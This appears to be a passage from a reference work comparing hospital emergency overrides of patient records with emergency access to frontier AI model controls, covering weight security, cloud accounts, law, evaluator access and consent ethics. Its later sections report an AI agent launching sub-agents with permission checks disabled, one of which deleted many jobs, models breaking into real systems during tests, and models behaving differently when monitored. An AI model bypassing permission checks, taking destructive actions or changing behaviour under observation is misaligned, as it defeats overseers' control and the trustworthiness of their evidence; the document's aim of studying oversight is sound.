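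Such software has an arithmetical problem when improper access is rare. Let b be the share of entries that are improper, s the share of those that the software flags, and f the share of proper entries that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged entries that are really improper is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 record views is improper, and that the software catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. Such software would be very good, yet only 7.4% of its flags would be correct. At a hospital with 100 million views a year, it would flag about 108,000, or nearly 300 a day.

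Emergency overrides are a much easier target. If 5% of them were improper, the same software would be right about 98% of the time. It would probably do worse in practice, because it looks for unusual access and every emergency is unusual. A reviewer with 18 overrides a day doesn't need statistics to find the suspicious ones, and simple comparisons with other records would be more useful. Software could pick out the overrides that opened locked records and check whether the patient was in the building at the time. The reviewer could then concentrate on those with no matching visit.

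The operator could also repeat the OAIC's comparison every month by sending each clinic a list of its overrides and asking a named manager to account for them.

### Penalties, and whether they deter anyone

Australian penalties are severe, but no civil penalty proceedings had begun by June 2025, so clinicians had little reason to fear a fine from the regulator. A person who knowingly uses information from a patient's record to decide on her insurance or employment can go to prison for five years. A provider that fails to report a possible breach faces a civil penalty of up to 1,500 penalty units, the units in which Australian law sets fines. When discussing providers' security duties, the Australian National Audit Office observed that legal requirements are "only effective risk controls when enforced".

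Employers can act without going to court. The North Norway hospital registered 22 breaches of its rules on patient records between 2011 and 2013, dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings. The other three trusts had no overall record of the consequences. The Bergen trust, which had registered 159 breaches, kept disciplinary decisions only in personnel files and did not want a central list. That protects employees' privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to learn that anyone was caught.

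These cases show that review sometimes happens and sometimes leads to punishment, but not that it deters improper overrides. Neither auditor measured whether staff made fewer of them after the checks began. Australian overrides grew between 2019 and 2022 while the operator was monitoring them, but this does not show whether monitoring deterred misuse. Use of the system may have grown just as fast, and nobody published how many overrides were improper in either year.

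Logging may deter misuse, since some staff in the Norwegian surveys said it had put them off reading information they needed. But the threat of review deters people only if they expect a review to happen. The North Norway hospital's procedure called for quarterly checks of six patients, or 24 a year. An employee tempted to look up a neighbour would have had almost nothing to fear from those checks, however harsh the penalty. At one Australian clinic, the manager did not know that overrides had occurred, so staff could reasonably expect not to be questioned about them.

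The Australian operator could rigorously test whether review deters improper overrides, because it receives a notice of every override. It could choose half of the clinics at random and, for a year, send their patients an automatic message and require a manager to explain each override within a week. Independent reviewers would then judge a sample of overrides from both halves without knowing which half each came from. Fewer improper overrides in the selected clinics would be good evidence of deterrence. The total number might also fall because clinicians stopped using the function when a patient needed it, so the reviewers would have to look for emergencies in which a locked record stayed closed.

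## What emergency access to frontier AI systems exists now?

Anthropic's published rule for employee access to model weights has no exception for emergencies. According to its May 2025 report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

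A hospital override has several of the same features, but at Anthropic they are part of the normal rules. Unlike a doctor, an engineer there can't authorise her own access. The published rule does not cover what happens if no colleague answers.

Anthropic had been moving towards this arrangement since at least July 2023, when it argued in *Frontier Model Security* that nobody should have persistent access to the most important systems, and that staff should ask a coworker for time-limited access instead. In October 2024, it planned to remove persistent high-privilege access to weights and give researchers tools that work without direct access to them. That plan is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In an April 2026 report on the risks of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic listed a second employee's approval among its most notable controls. It also required privileged cloud accounts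 to sign in again every hour and rejected sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

Each of these controls makes theft harder but could also delay someone dealing with an emergency. An engineer who was already connected could lose access within the hour if the sign-in service failed, and she might be unable to work from anywhere else if the office network failed.

Anthropic may well have an emergency route that it has not made public. In the April report, it redacted a footnote to the approval rule, citing intellectual property. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's next report, found that six of the ten weight-security controls in that report had redacted caveats, with no indication of which six. The May 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work, so some exceptions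 existed then, but it did not describe them there.

Anthropic (2026) says it redacts the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, which is a reasonable motive for secrecy. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, receive the full version. But a developer could disclose that an emergency route exists, and how often staff have used it, without explaining how to get through it. Ontario, for example, publishes its override policy without giving strangers access to patients' records.

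### Who the protections leave out

Anthropic designed its weight protections to stop most outside attackers and some insiders, but not state attackers with novel techniques or "sophisticated insiders". The April report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request time-limited access to those systems.

Almost anyone who could use an emergency route would fit that definition. The published protections therefore give little assurance about the people who would use it, although the second approval must still make it harder for one of them to act alone. Hospitals have a similar problem, because a doctor who overrides a restriction is also a trusted insider. However, one override does not normally open every record in the hospital.

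Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stricter controls for the whole industry. For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it calls for measures to stop even malicious employees with the highest level of access from causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects these measures to limit the ability of staff, up to the chief executive, to get around their company's internal usage policy. An emergency override that the chief executive could use alone would be hard to reconcile with such limits. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

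Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even its narrower standard. The dispute began with a forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, and partly concerns staff at partner organisations who can physically reach the machines that hold the weights but don't have permission to use them. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access and audit logs, so an emergency procedure would have to cover the partners' administrators too.

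OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the new Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It has sections on managing security risks and on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the security measures include encrypting unreleased weights and requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. The effect of this approval requirement in an emergency would depend on which actions OpenAI counts as sensitive and how quickly the approvers could respond.

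Other developers also promise to protect model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that every policy it studied included a commitment to secure weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. That commitment does not by itself establish how authorised people would get access if the usual route failed.

### Exceptions that left no record

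Two incidents in Anthropic's August report involved exceptions to other safeguards. Neither gave anyone access to model weights, but they show how an exception can remove both a check and the record that the check was missing.

From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who supplied human feedback on Anthropic's models worked without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging of anything they would have flagged, so nobody reviewed that material. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

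In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

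Ferreira's hospital design avoids this failure by writing the log entry before the doctor gets access. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. An emergency route into those clusters would need its own log, which the person using the route could not switch off.

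### Emergency accounts in the cloud

Anthropic's list of controls includes cloud storage restrictions and privileged cloud identities, so its systems resemble those of other large cloud customers in this respect. Such customers usually keep one or more emergency administrator accounts outside the normal sign-in process, for use when a normal login fails.

Microsoft's documentation for its sign-in service, Entra ID, advises customers to have at least two emergency access accounts. These accounts permanently hold the highest administrative role, belong to no individual and don't depend on the customer's own login system. Microsoft also advises customers to store the means of signing in, such as a physical security key, in secure places known to a few people, to set an alert for every use, and to test the accounts regularly. The accounts are meant for situations such as a failed login provider,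 a telephone outage that stops people receiving security codes, or the departure of the last administrator. Google similarly advises customers to have more than one "super administrator" and to keep a spare security key somewhere safe.

An account of this kind mainly serves to restore access, one of the five privileged actions. But it has the highest administrative role, which usually lets its user grant themselves other permissions. If a developer kept model weights in the same cloud environment, an account meant for repairing the login service might therefore also let its user copy them. The developer could prevent this by encrypting the weights with a key that the cloud administrator does not control.

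Anthropic's published lists of controls do not mention emergency accounts. A frontier developer probably has some form of emergency access, since most large organisations need a way to regain access after a login failure, but outsiders can only guess whether it exists and what it covers.

### The argument against standing emergency accounts

Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, argue that standing emergency accounts are "fundamentally flawed" and often contribute to the incidents they are supposed to help with. An attacker can exploit an account with permanent powers at any time and use it to reach other systems. When permanent powers are normal, auditors also have trouble telling suspicious permissions from routine ones.

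They would keep the emergency accounts but remove their permissions, so that an account could only be used to request them. Several authorised people would have to approve the request. The software would then grant the permissions for a short, preset period and withdraw them automatically. It would also alert the security team as soon as the account became active.

This is close to Anthropic's everyday rule for access to model weights, but with more approvers and a more prominent alert. A developer with such an everyday rule has less need for a special emergency route when a request can wait a few minutes, because anyone with a good reason and a colleague willing to approve the request can already get temporary access.

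The evidence for the argument is weaker than its wording suggests, because none of the cases Bistolfi and colleagues cite began, as they describe them, with an emergency account. They attribute their main example, a breach at Microsoft, to an account with "exactly this type of elevated access", but they also say the attackers entered through an old test account that had built up privileges over time. From there the attackers reached an application with greater powers, created more applications and read corporate email. The other cases include databases left open to the public, stolen customer passwords and an administrator deceived by a phishing attack.

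These cases show that powerful accounts are dangerous when nobody is watching them. An emergency account carries some of that danger because people rarely use it and may forget about it. But if the company follows Microsoft's advice, any sign-in triggers an alert, so its use is much easier to notice than that of a forgotten test account. The alert does not stop a thief who needs only a few minutes. *The Data Enclave Advantage* is also a company white paper promoting its own method of granting temporary access, so it is likely to emphasise the dangers of the alternative.

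### When the approval service is down

The main objection to temporary grants is that the approval software can fail. It needs a working network, a login service, a way to reach the approvers and a system that switches the permissions on. An emergency may disable any of these.

Facebook had a failure of this kind in October 2021. A faulty command during maintenance disconnected its data centres from the internet for about six hours. The outage also broke the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

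A rough calculation shows why the software may matter more than the people. Suppose a developer has ten eligible approvers, each of whom answers within ten minutes at night with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that none answers is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If two must approve, the request fails when fewer than two answer:

(1 + 10) × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%.

Adding five more approvers would cut this to about 0.05%. But an approval service that is down for nine hours a year is unavailable about 0.1% of the time, and adding approvers doesn't change that. That figure understates the risk in an emergency, because the fault or attack that caused the emergency may also have taken down the approval service. If the service were down in one emergency out of five, at least 20% of emergency requests would fail, however many approvers were available.

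The two approaches can work together if the standing account has a narrow scope. Staff could use a sealed account that can only repair the login and approval services to restore the normal route, and two people would then approve anything more serious. Somebody who stole the account could still do harm, for example by adding a false approver, so any use would need to trigger an immediate alarm. The company would also need a way to stop a model without relying on the approval service, since repairs might take hours.

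### A legal duty to be able to stop

European law comes closest to requiring an emergency control, but it gives that control to the people using an AI system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

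The Act passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027 for many of them and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A model and a system are different things in this law. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that a model is the trained artefact, while a system is an application built on it. One model can underlie many systems. An employer that presses the stop button on its recruitment software halts that software, but the model keeps running on the developer's servers for everyone else. The employer has no access to the model's weights and doesn't need it to stop the software.

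Separate duties apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Signatories commit to securing their models and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, the first report is due within five days. These duties help the authorities learn about an incident but give officials no way to intervene during it.

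The Act allows outside access to a general-purpose model for one purpose, evaluation. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it may ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for refusing access became possible under the Act's timetable in August 2026. The procedure involves consulting a board of national representatives and sending the developer a request that gives reasons and sets a deadline, so it suits an investigation much better than an emergency.

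### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported in advance. Anthropic's published framework covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

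Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Developers that break their published commitments face financial penalties.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident would exclude many abuses of an emergency route, because it covers unauthorised access to weights only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If an employee falsely declared an emergency and copied a model, the incident would not have to be reported on that ground until somebody was hurt, and by then nobody could recall the copy. Australia's rule for health records has a much lower threshold, since a provider must report as soon as someone may have broken the access rules.

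SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. While SB 53 was before the legislature, a committee amendment would have added the much weaker requirement that developers disclose whether they still had this ability.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group ARI, criticises the law for lacking any emergency response. The federal government would need to act fast if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, so ARI wants a federal law to give government experts the legal authority to plan for and respond to such a case.

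With that authority, a government could order a developer to stop a model, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend access to two models. Or it could require developers to give officials direct access to the controls. An order works only if the developer is willing and able to obey, but it creates no new key that could be stolen. Direct access would still work if the developer refused or had lost control of its own staff, but it would raise the same objections as key escrow. A law that requires a shutdown control therefore does not settle whether outsiders should be able to use it.

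### How much outside evaluators can see

Some outsiders already have deep access to frontier models. Developers let independent organisations test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, often before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing the access these evaluators receive.

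| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers to questions, and minimal information about it | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word, and substantial information | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal workings, and comprehensive information | A step-change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

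Charnock and colleagues intend their three levels to make the EU Code more precise. Hurel and colleagues quote the Code's promise of "sufficient access, information, time and resources" for independent evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code also calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. They match their levels to the Code's terms: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes.

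People do not yet use the levels consistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt them but allow evaluators to fine-tune the model at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in white-box access. This matters for safety because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

More access makes an evaluation more reliable, because an evaluator who sees only a model's answers may miss a dangerous ability that its safeguards hide. But it also creates more opportunities for theft. Hurel and colleagues note that after Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, the complete weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled interface, without giving them the weights. They also suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically. These would help prevent outsiders from keeping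 access beyond the agreed period, a risk that Hurel and colleagues call access persistence.

Anthropic had a related problem with contractors, some of whom exploited a flaw in a data-labelling platform to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic took weeks to find out, and did so through an outside tip in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights.

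### Why evaluation access is not emergency access

An evaluation takes preparation, and Charnock and colleagues found periods ranging from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Before the work starts, the two sides have to agree on what the evaluator may see, sign confidentiality agreements and set up secure accounts. An emergency responder might have only ten minutes. The secure enclaves that could let evaluators study a model without seeing its weights also require scheduling, because all the parties still need to be online at once.

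Preparation can also fail. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models this way. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that outside testing has restarted. A stranger given the same access in a hurry probably wouldn't have met any of those requirements.

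Evaluators also lack the powers that most emergencies would require. Their job is to inspect a model and sometimes to alter a test version of it. Hurel and colleagues list seven types of evaluator access, from reading answers to examining the computing infrastructure, but none includes the power to stop the model that customers are using. An evaluator with full infrastructure access, the highest level, might be able to stop it in practice but would have no agreed right to do so. The same evaluator may be able to copy the model's weights, which is much riskier than stopping the model.

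Evaluators usually need an invitation from the developer, which decides how much they see and for how long, and can end a voluntary arrangement. A trusted party with emergency access would need to get in even when the developer was unable or unwilling to agree. The RUSI framework was not designed for that case, because Hurel and colleagues considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not regulators or the police.

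## What changes when the system being opened is not a patient?

When a doctor overrides the restriction on a patient's record, the doctor sets aside a decision the patient had a right to make. AI developers do not treat their models as having any such right. Hospital override rules depend on the patient's consent in several ways, so a developer that copied them would have to work out which parts still make sense without consent.

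### What a patient's consent does

A patient's consent determines which parts of a medical record are locked. Under the EU's 2025 regulation on health data, patients will be able to restrict clinicians' access to all or part of their electronic record, according to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*. Clinicians will not see that a restriction exists, under a clause reproduced by the consultancy Ringholm. Patients do not have to show that their choice is sensible, so two people with the same diagnosis can make opposite choices and the record system has to follow both.

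Consent also explains why an override needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the patient as having a veto, which lets one non-expert overrule many expert physicians. If a capable adult refuses a substantial intervention in her body or private sphere, doctors may not go ahead just because it would help her. The main exception is severe danger to other people.

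Philosophers disagree about why a patient's veto deserves so much weight. One answer is that it protects patients, who usually know their own good better than their doctors do. But this doesn't explain why a hospital should respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving blood transfusion. Autonomy, or governing one's own life, explains that case better. It explains less well why a surgeon wrongs an anaesthetised patient by experimenting on him, since the patient wasn't trying to do anything that the surgeon could thwart. Other accounts appeal to preventing abuse, public trust in medicine, ownership of one's body, freedom from arbitrary control, or a sense of personal integrity.

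Finally, consent gives one person, the patient, standing to complain. The EU regulation will entitle patients to know who has accessed their data. If the woman in the ambulance later learns that a stranger opened her record, she can object without proving injury, because the record was hers and he needed either her agreement or a good reason to open it.

### How doctors justify acting without it

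An unconscious patient can't consent, so defenders of consent often say that doctors may presume her consent. Critics call this a fiction, because not carrying a card that refuses treatment isn't the same as agreeing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a more defensible reading, which is that the patient would have agreed if she had been able to decide, because most people would and nothing suggests that she is an exception. A consent directive does suggest that she is an exception, but the evidence is weak if she made the directive without thinking about emergencies, to keep out a neighbour who works at the hospital.

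English law instead requires anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question, to act in that person's best interests. According to the official commentary, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* doesn't define "best interests" because it covers such a wide range of decisions.

The General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* gives British doctors more detailed instructions. Before disclosing information about a patient who lacks capacity, they must consider whether the decision could wait until she recovers, what she has said in the past, and what people close to her know about her wishes. In a medical emergency, they should promptly pass relevant information to those treating her. If she recovers, they should tell her about any disclosure she would not reasonably have expected.

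Presumed consent and best interests are both based on the patient's own wishes or good, but a serious threat to other people can justify disclosure even when a capable patient has refused. The General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* gives the examples of a patient who is unfit to drive and one with a serious communicable disease. The doctor must weigh the harm that disclosure would do to the patient, and to public trust in doctors, against the harm to others if the information stays private. The doctor must also consider whether the harm to others could be prevented without breaching the patient's privacy and, if not, how to intrude as little as possible. The doctor must then record the reasons for the decision.

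The GMC tells doctors that they should usually accept a capable patient's refusal of disclosure if it endangers only her, even at the risk of her death. It allows disclosure in very exceptional cases to prevent a serious crime against her, but calls the law here uncertain. Cave's *Disclosure of Confidential Information to Protect the Patient* also finds the law vague on this point and describes the public interest defence as one that protects third parties. The EU regulation is less deferential, because its exception covers the patient's vital interests as well as other people's.

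### A lock that protects other people

A developer restricts access to its model weights because they are valuable property and a thief could use them to hurt the public. It restricts access to the surrounding systems partly because they hold users' data. None of these reasons concerns the model's wishes, and on the usual view of what a model is, someone who overrides the controls doesn't owe the model a justification.

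Presumed consent and best interests don't apply when the system is not a patient. That leaves danger to other people and the developer's permission as justifications for emergency access. The developer can give permission where only its property is at stake, as a homeowner can let a locksmith break down the door. But it can't give permission on behalf of the people whom a thief might attack with a stolen copy of the system.

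With AI systems, the risks and benefits of emergency access also fall on different people. When a doctor opens the unconscious woman's record, she gets the treatment and loses the privacy, so it makes sense to ask what she would have chosen. Suppose a developer fears an attacker is about to destroy its servers, and an engineer copies the weights to an outside machine to save them. The developer gains a backup, but its wishes are a poor guide here because strangers bear most of the added risk of misuse.

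The GMC's weighing test would work better. A reviewer could ask what harm outsiders faced without the override, what harm the override exposed them to, and whether a smaller step would have been enough. The engineer would have a weak answer to the first question, because losing the weights might ruin the company but would endanger the public only if people depended on the model for something vital.

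Presumed consent also lets doctors open the record by default, since nearly every unconscious patient would want them to know about her allergies. A developer has no such default, because an emergency such as a suspected theft may call for less access than usual.

Some of the reasons for requiring consent still apply, but to other people. The public needs to trust that a developer's staff won't declare an emergency for their own convenience. People who rely on a model have an interest in not being at the mercy of whoever holds its controls. The reasons based on personal integrity and ownership of one's body don't apply, unless the model has a life that can go well or badly for it.

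### Nobody reads the access history

Without a patient, an improper override may also go unnoticed. Patients' tips helped expose snooping at St. Olavs Hospital, but models don't check their own access histories or report misuse. The developer may not notice either, since copying the weights leaves the originals in place. If a thief used the copy to attack a company months later, the company would have no obvious way to connect the attack with an override.

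A developer must therefore make someone responsible for noticing misuse. That person would need the full log and the authority to demand explanations, and should not report to the people whose overrides they check. British medicine has a partial precedent in the Caldicott guardian, a senior person responsible for the confidentiality of patients' information. The GMC advises doctors considering a disclosure in the public interest to consult a Caldicott guardian, or a similar expert, who has no direct connection with the intended use.

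A patient reads her access history because it is about her. An appointed reviewer lacks that personal stake and may start to skim after a year of finding nothing. The Australian operator's staff wrote to clinics about every override but did not report the suspicious answers to the regulator. A developer could occasionally add a test override with a poor reason and see whether the reviewer questions it.

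### Where consent returns

Emergency access to an AI system can expose people who do have rights over what the developer opens. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. To find out whether a model has helped somebody plan an attack, an inspector may have to read users' conversations, many of which may belong to people who did nothing wrong.

A developer doesn't owe its users a doctor's professional duty of confidentiality, but data protection law can still cover their conversations. The General Medical Council warns in *Disclosing patients’ personal information* that under the GDPR, the main European data protection law, implied consent is unlikely to be enough for sharing personal data and is not enough for health data. A user who types in her symptoms has given the developer health data, so where the GDPR applies, an engineer could not treat her continued use of the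 service as consent to share it. The developer may have other lawful grounds for sharing it.

Asking every user for consent first would be unworkable in an emergency. The GMC accepts that a doctor sometimes can't seek consent because there are too many records or too little time. Consent may also be a poor safeguard for some uses of health data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main risk is a breach of data security. Few patients can judge that risk, so they need legal and technical safeguards, and a democratic decision about any risk that remains.

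The same reasoning applies to a clause in a chatbot's terms of service that lets staff read conversations in an emergency. A user can't tell how often or how carefully staff will do this, so her clicking "agree" is weak evidence that she has accepted the risk.

A narrow scope would protect her better. Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day, spread evenly, and investigators want to know what happened during one hour. The log for that hour would contain about 417,000 conversations. If software first picked out the one in 10,000 that contained a suspicious request, an inspector would open about 42. The software might miss some, and the inspector might have to widen the search, but could give a reason each time it was widened.

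The inspector could often test the model with their own prompts and would not need to read any conversations. A developer should therefore separate permission to inspect a model from permission to read what users wrote.

Users can also do some of the reviewing that a patient would do. The developer could tell those 42 people afterwards that somebody had read their conversations, and why. The GMC makes an exception where telling a patient would undermine the purpose of the disclosure, for example by hampering the investigation of a serious crime. A developer would need a similar exception for users it suspects. Notification would also miss some of the people affected. If a user had described her sister's illness, the developer would probably have no way to reach the sister.

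### One record, or a service for millions

A mistaken override of a medical record usually harms one patient, whereas stopping a model affects everyone who uses it. If a stop meant that 10 million people each lost an hour of work, the total loss would be about 5,000 working years. If some of those people were doctors treating patients, the stop could do the same kind of harm as a locked record. The size of the loss is a reason to allow smaller stops, such as cutting off one customer or one function, but not a reason to do without a stop control, because a dangerous model could also hurt a great many people.

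Public health is a closer comparison here than the treatment of a single patient. A change in traffic rules can alter accident rates on a large scale, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody thinks each citizen has to consent to it. Governments can claim authority from law and elections, which a developer's staff can't. The staff would have a better claim to stop a widely used model if a law or a published policy had set the conditions for doing so in advance.

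Someone who holds a model's controls may also be able to do much more than a doctor who opens a record. Opening the record gives the doctor information but not permission to operate, while someone who can alter a model can change what it does for every user. An engineer who switched off a safeguard to diagnose a fault and forgot to switch it back on could put far more people at risk than a doctor who snooped in a record.

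In medicine, consent needs to be more robust when a procedure has greater risk or impact, and when practitioners have conflicts of interest or little supervision. A model's consent isn't available, but the same factors could determine how much checking an override needs. They are strong reasons not to let one engineer alter a model alone. They are also reasons not to let the company alone decide whether to stop a model, since it may lose revenue for every hour the model is offline.

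### A system that may behave differently when watched

A medical record does not change when a doctor reads it, but an inspector who runs a model to see what it does prompts new behaviour from it, which may depend on how the model interprets the situation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studies this problem as monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave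 differently when monitored.

An inspector with ten minutes to decide whether a model is dangerous may therefore see something different from what customers saw. The review afterwards also becomes harder, because investigators will struggle to judge whether the override was justified if they can't establish what the model was doing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts such investigations as part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring in use.

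A model that behaves differently under observation is not necessarily hiding something. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. An emergency inspection could therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

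Where possible, responders should rely on logs recorded before they arrived. They should also be able to stop a model that appears to be causing serious harm without first finishing an inspection. The stop has to work from outside the model so that it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If both run on the same underlying model, stopping that model would also stop the monitor, so responders would need another way to see what was happening.

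### Could an AI system have a claim of its own?

Treating a model purely as property may turn out to be a mistake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) discusses two routes by which an AI system could become a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. It might be conscious, or it might be an agent that sets and pursues its own goals. The agency route is more controversial, because many philosophers hold that nothing without consciousness can be a moral patient. Some also think that consciousness alone is not enough. The paper argues that a system that could suffer and pursue its own goals would very plausibly merit moral consideration, but that its interests and rights could be quite different from ours.

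*Exploring model welfare* describes a research programme that Anthropic has started on the subject. In January 2026, the company published a new "constitution" to guide how its Claude models behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the company entertains the idea that Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company wants neither to overstate that likelihood nor to dismiss it. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, a commentary on such views, quotes the constitution's commitment to a future in which AI systems receive care and respect in light of the truth about their moral status. These statements leave open whether Claude has interests and what such interests would entitle it to in an emergency.

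Moral status would not automatically give a model a veto over being inspected. A newborn baby has full moral status, but other people make her medical decisions. Even a capable patient's refusal can be overridden when others face death or serious harm. If a model were causing such harm, its refusal would not make an emergency inspection wrong, even if it had all the rights an adult has over her medical record. This argument holds whether or not the model is conscious.

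The medical precedent fits inspection better than the other privileged controls, since the GMC's rule concerns only the disclosure of information. The nearest precedent for stopping a model is probably forced isolation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as something a public health emergency can warrant. Retraining a model against its wishes would be more like altering somebody's character, and compulsory psychiatric treatment is at best a distant and contested precedent for that. Deleting a model has no medical equivalent that a doctor could defend.

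A duty to minimise harm is easier to accept. If deleting a model might wrong it, responders can stop running it and keep the weights. Before changing a model, they can save the original version. Both steps take few resources and preserve evidence for the review. An extra copy gives thieves another target, but the added risk should be small if the copy stays in the storage that already protects the weights.

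The model might also have a right to be heard. The GMC tells doctors to involve patients who lack capacity as far as they want and are able, and to consider the views of an advocate where appropriate. A developer could have the reviewer read any objection from the model, but it is hard to know how much that objection should count. A patient's earlier wishes are good evidence because she formed them over a life that other people witnessed, whereas a developer shapes a model's stated preferences through training and could probably train it to welcome inspection or to protest against it.

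The other medical tests are even harder to apply to a model. Doctors can guess what an unconscious patient would want because they know what most people want, but nobody knows what most models would want, or whether the question makes sense. Doctors also know that pain and early death are usually bad for a patient. It is unclear whether pausing a model harms it if it can later resume from the same weights.

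With so much uncertainty, a model's objection should not delay stopping it when people are in danger, but the objection could still count before anyone makes a permanent change. The GMC asks doctors to consider whether a decision can wait until the patient regains capacity. A decision to delete a model can usually wait once the developer has stopped it and secured its weights.

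## What would a break-glass procedure for AI controls look like?

The procedure described here was devised for this reference, and nobody has tried it as a whole. It combines the parts of a hospital override with rules that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Under this procedure, one person may stop a model, several must agree to change it, and emergency powers almost never allow anyone to copy its weights.

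### Adapting the hospital override

A hospital override has a trigger, a requester, a scope, a time limit, a log, an alert, a review and a sanction. Only the log carries over to AI controls unchanged, including Ferreira's rule that the software writes the entry before granting access.

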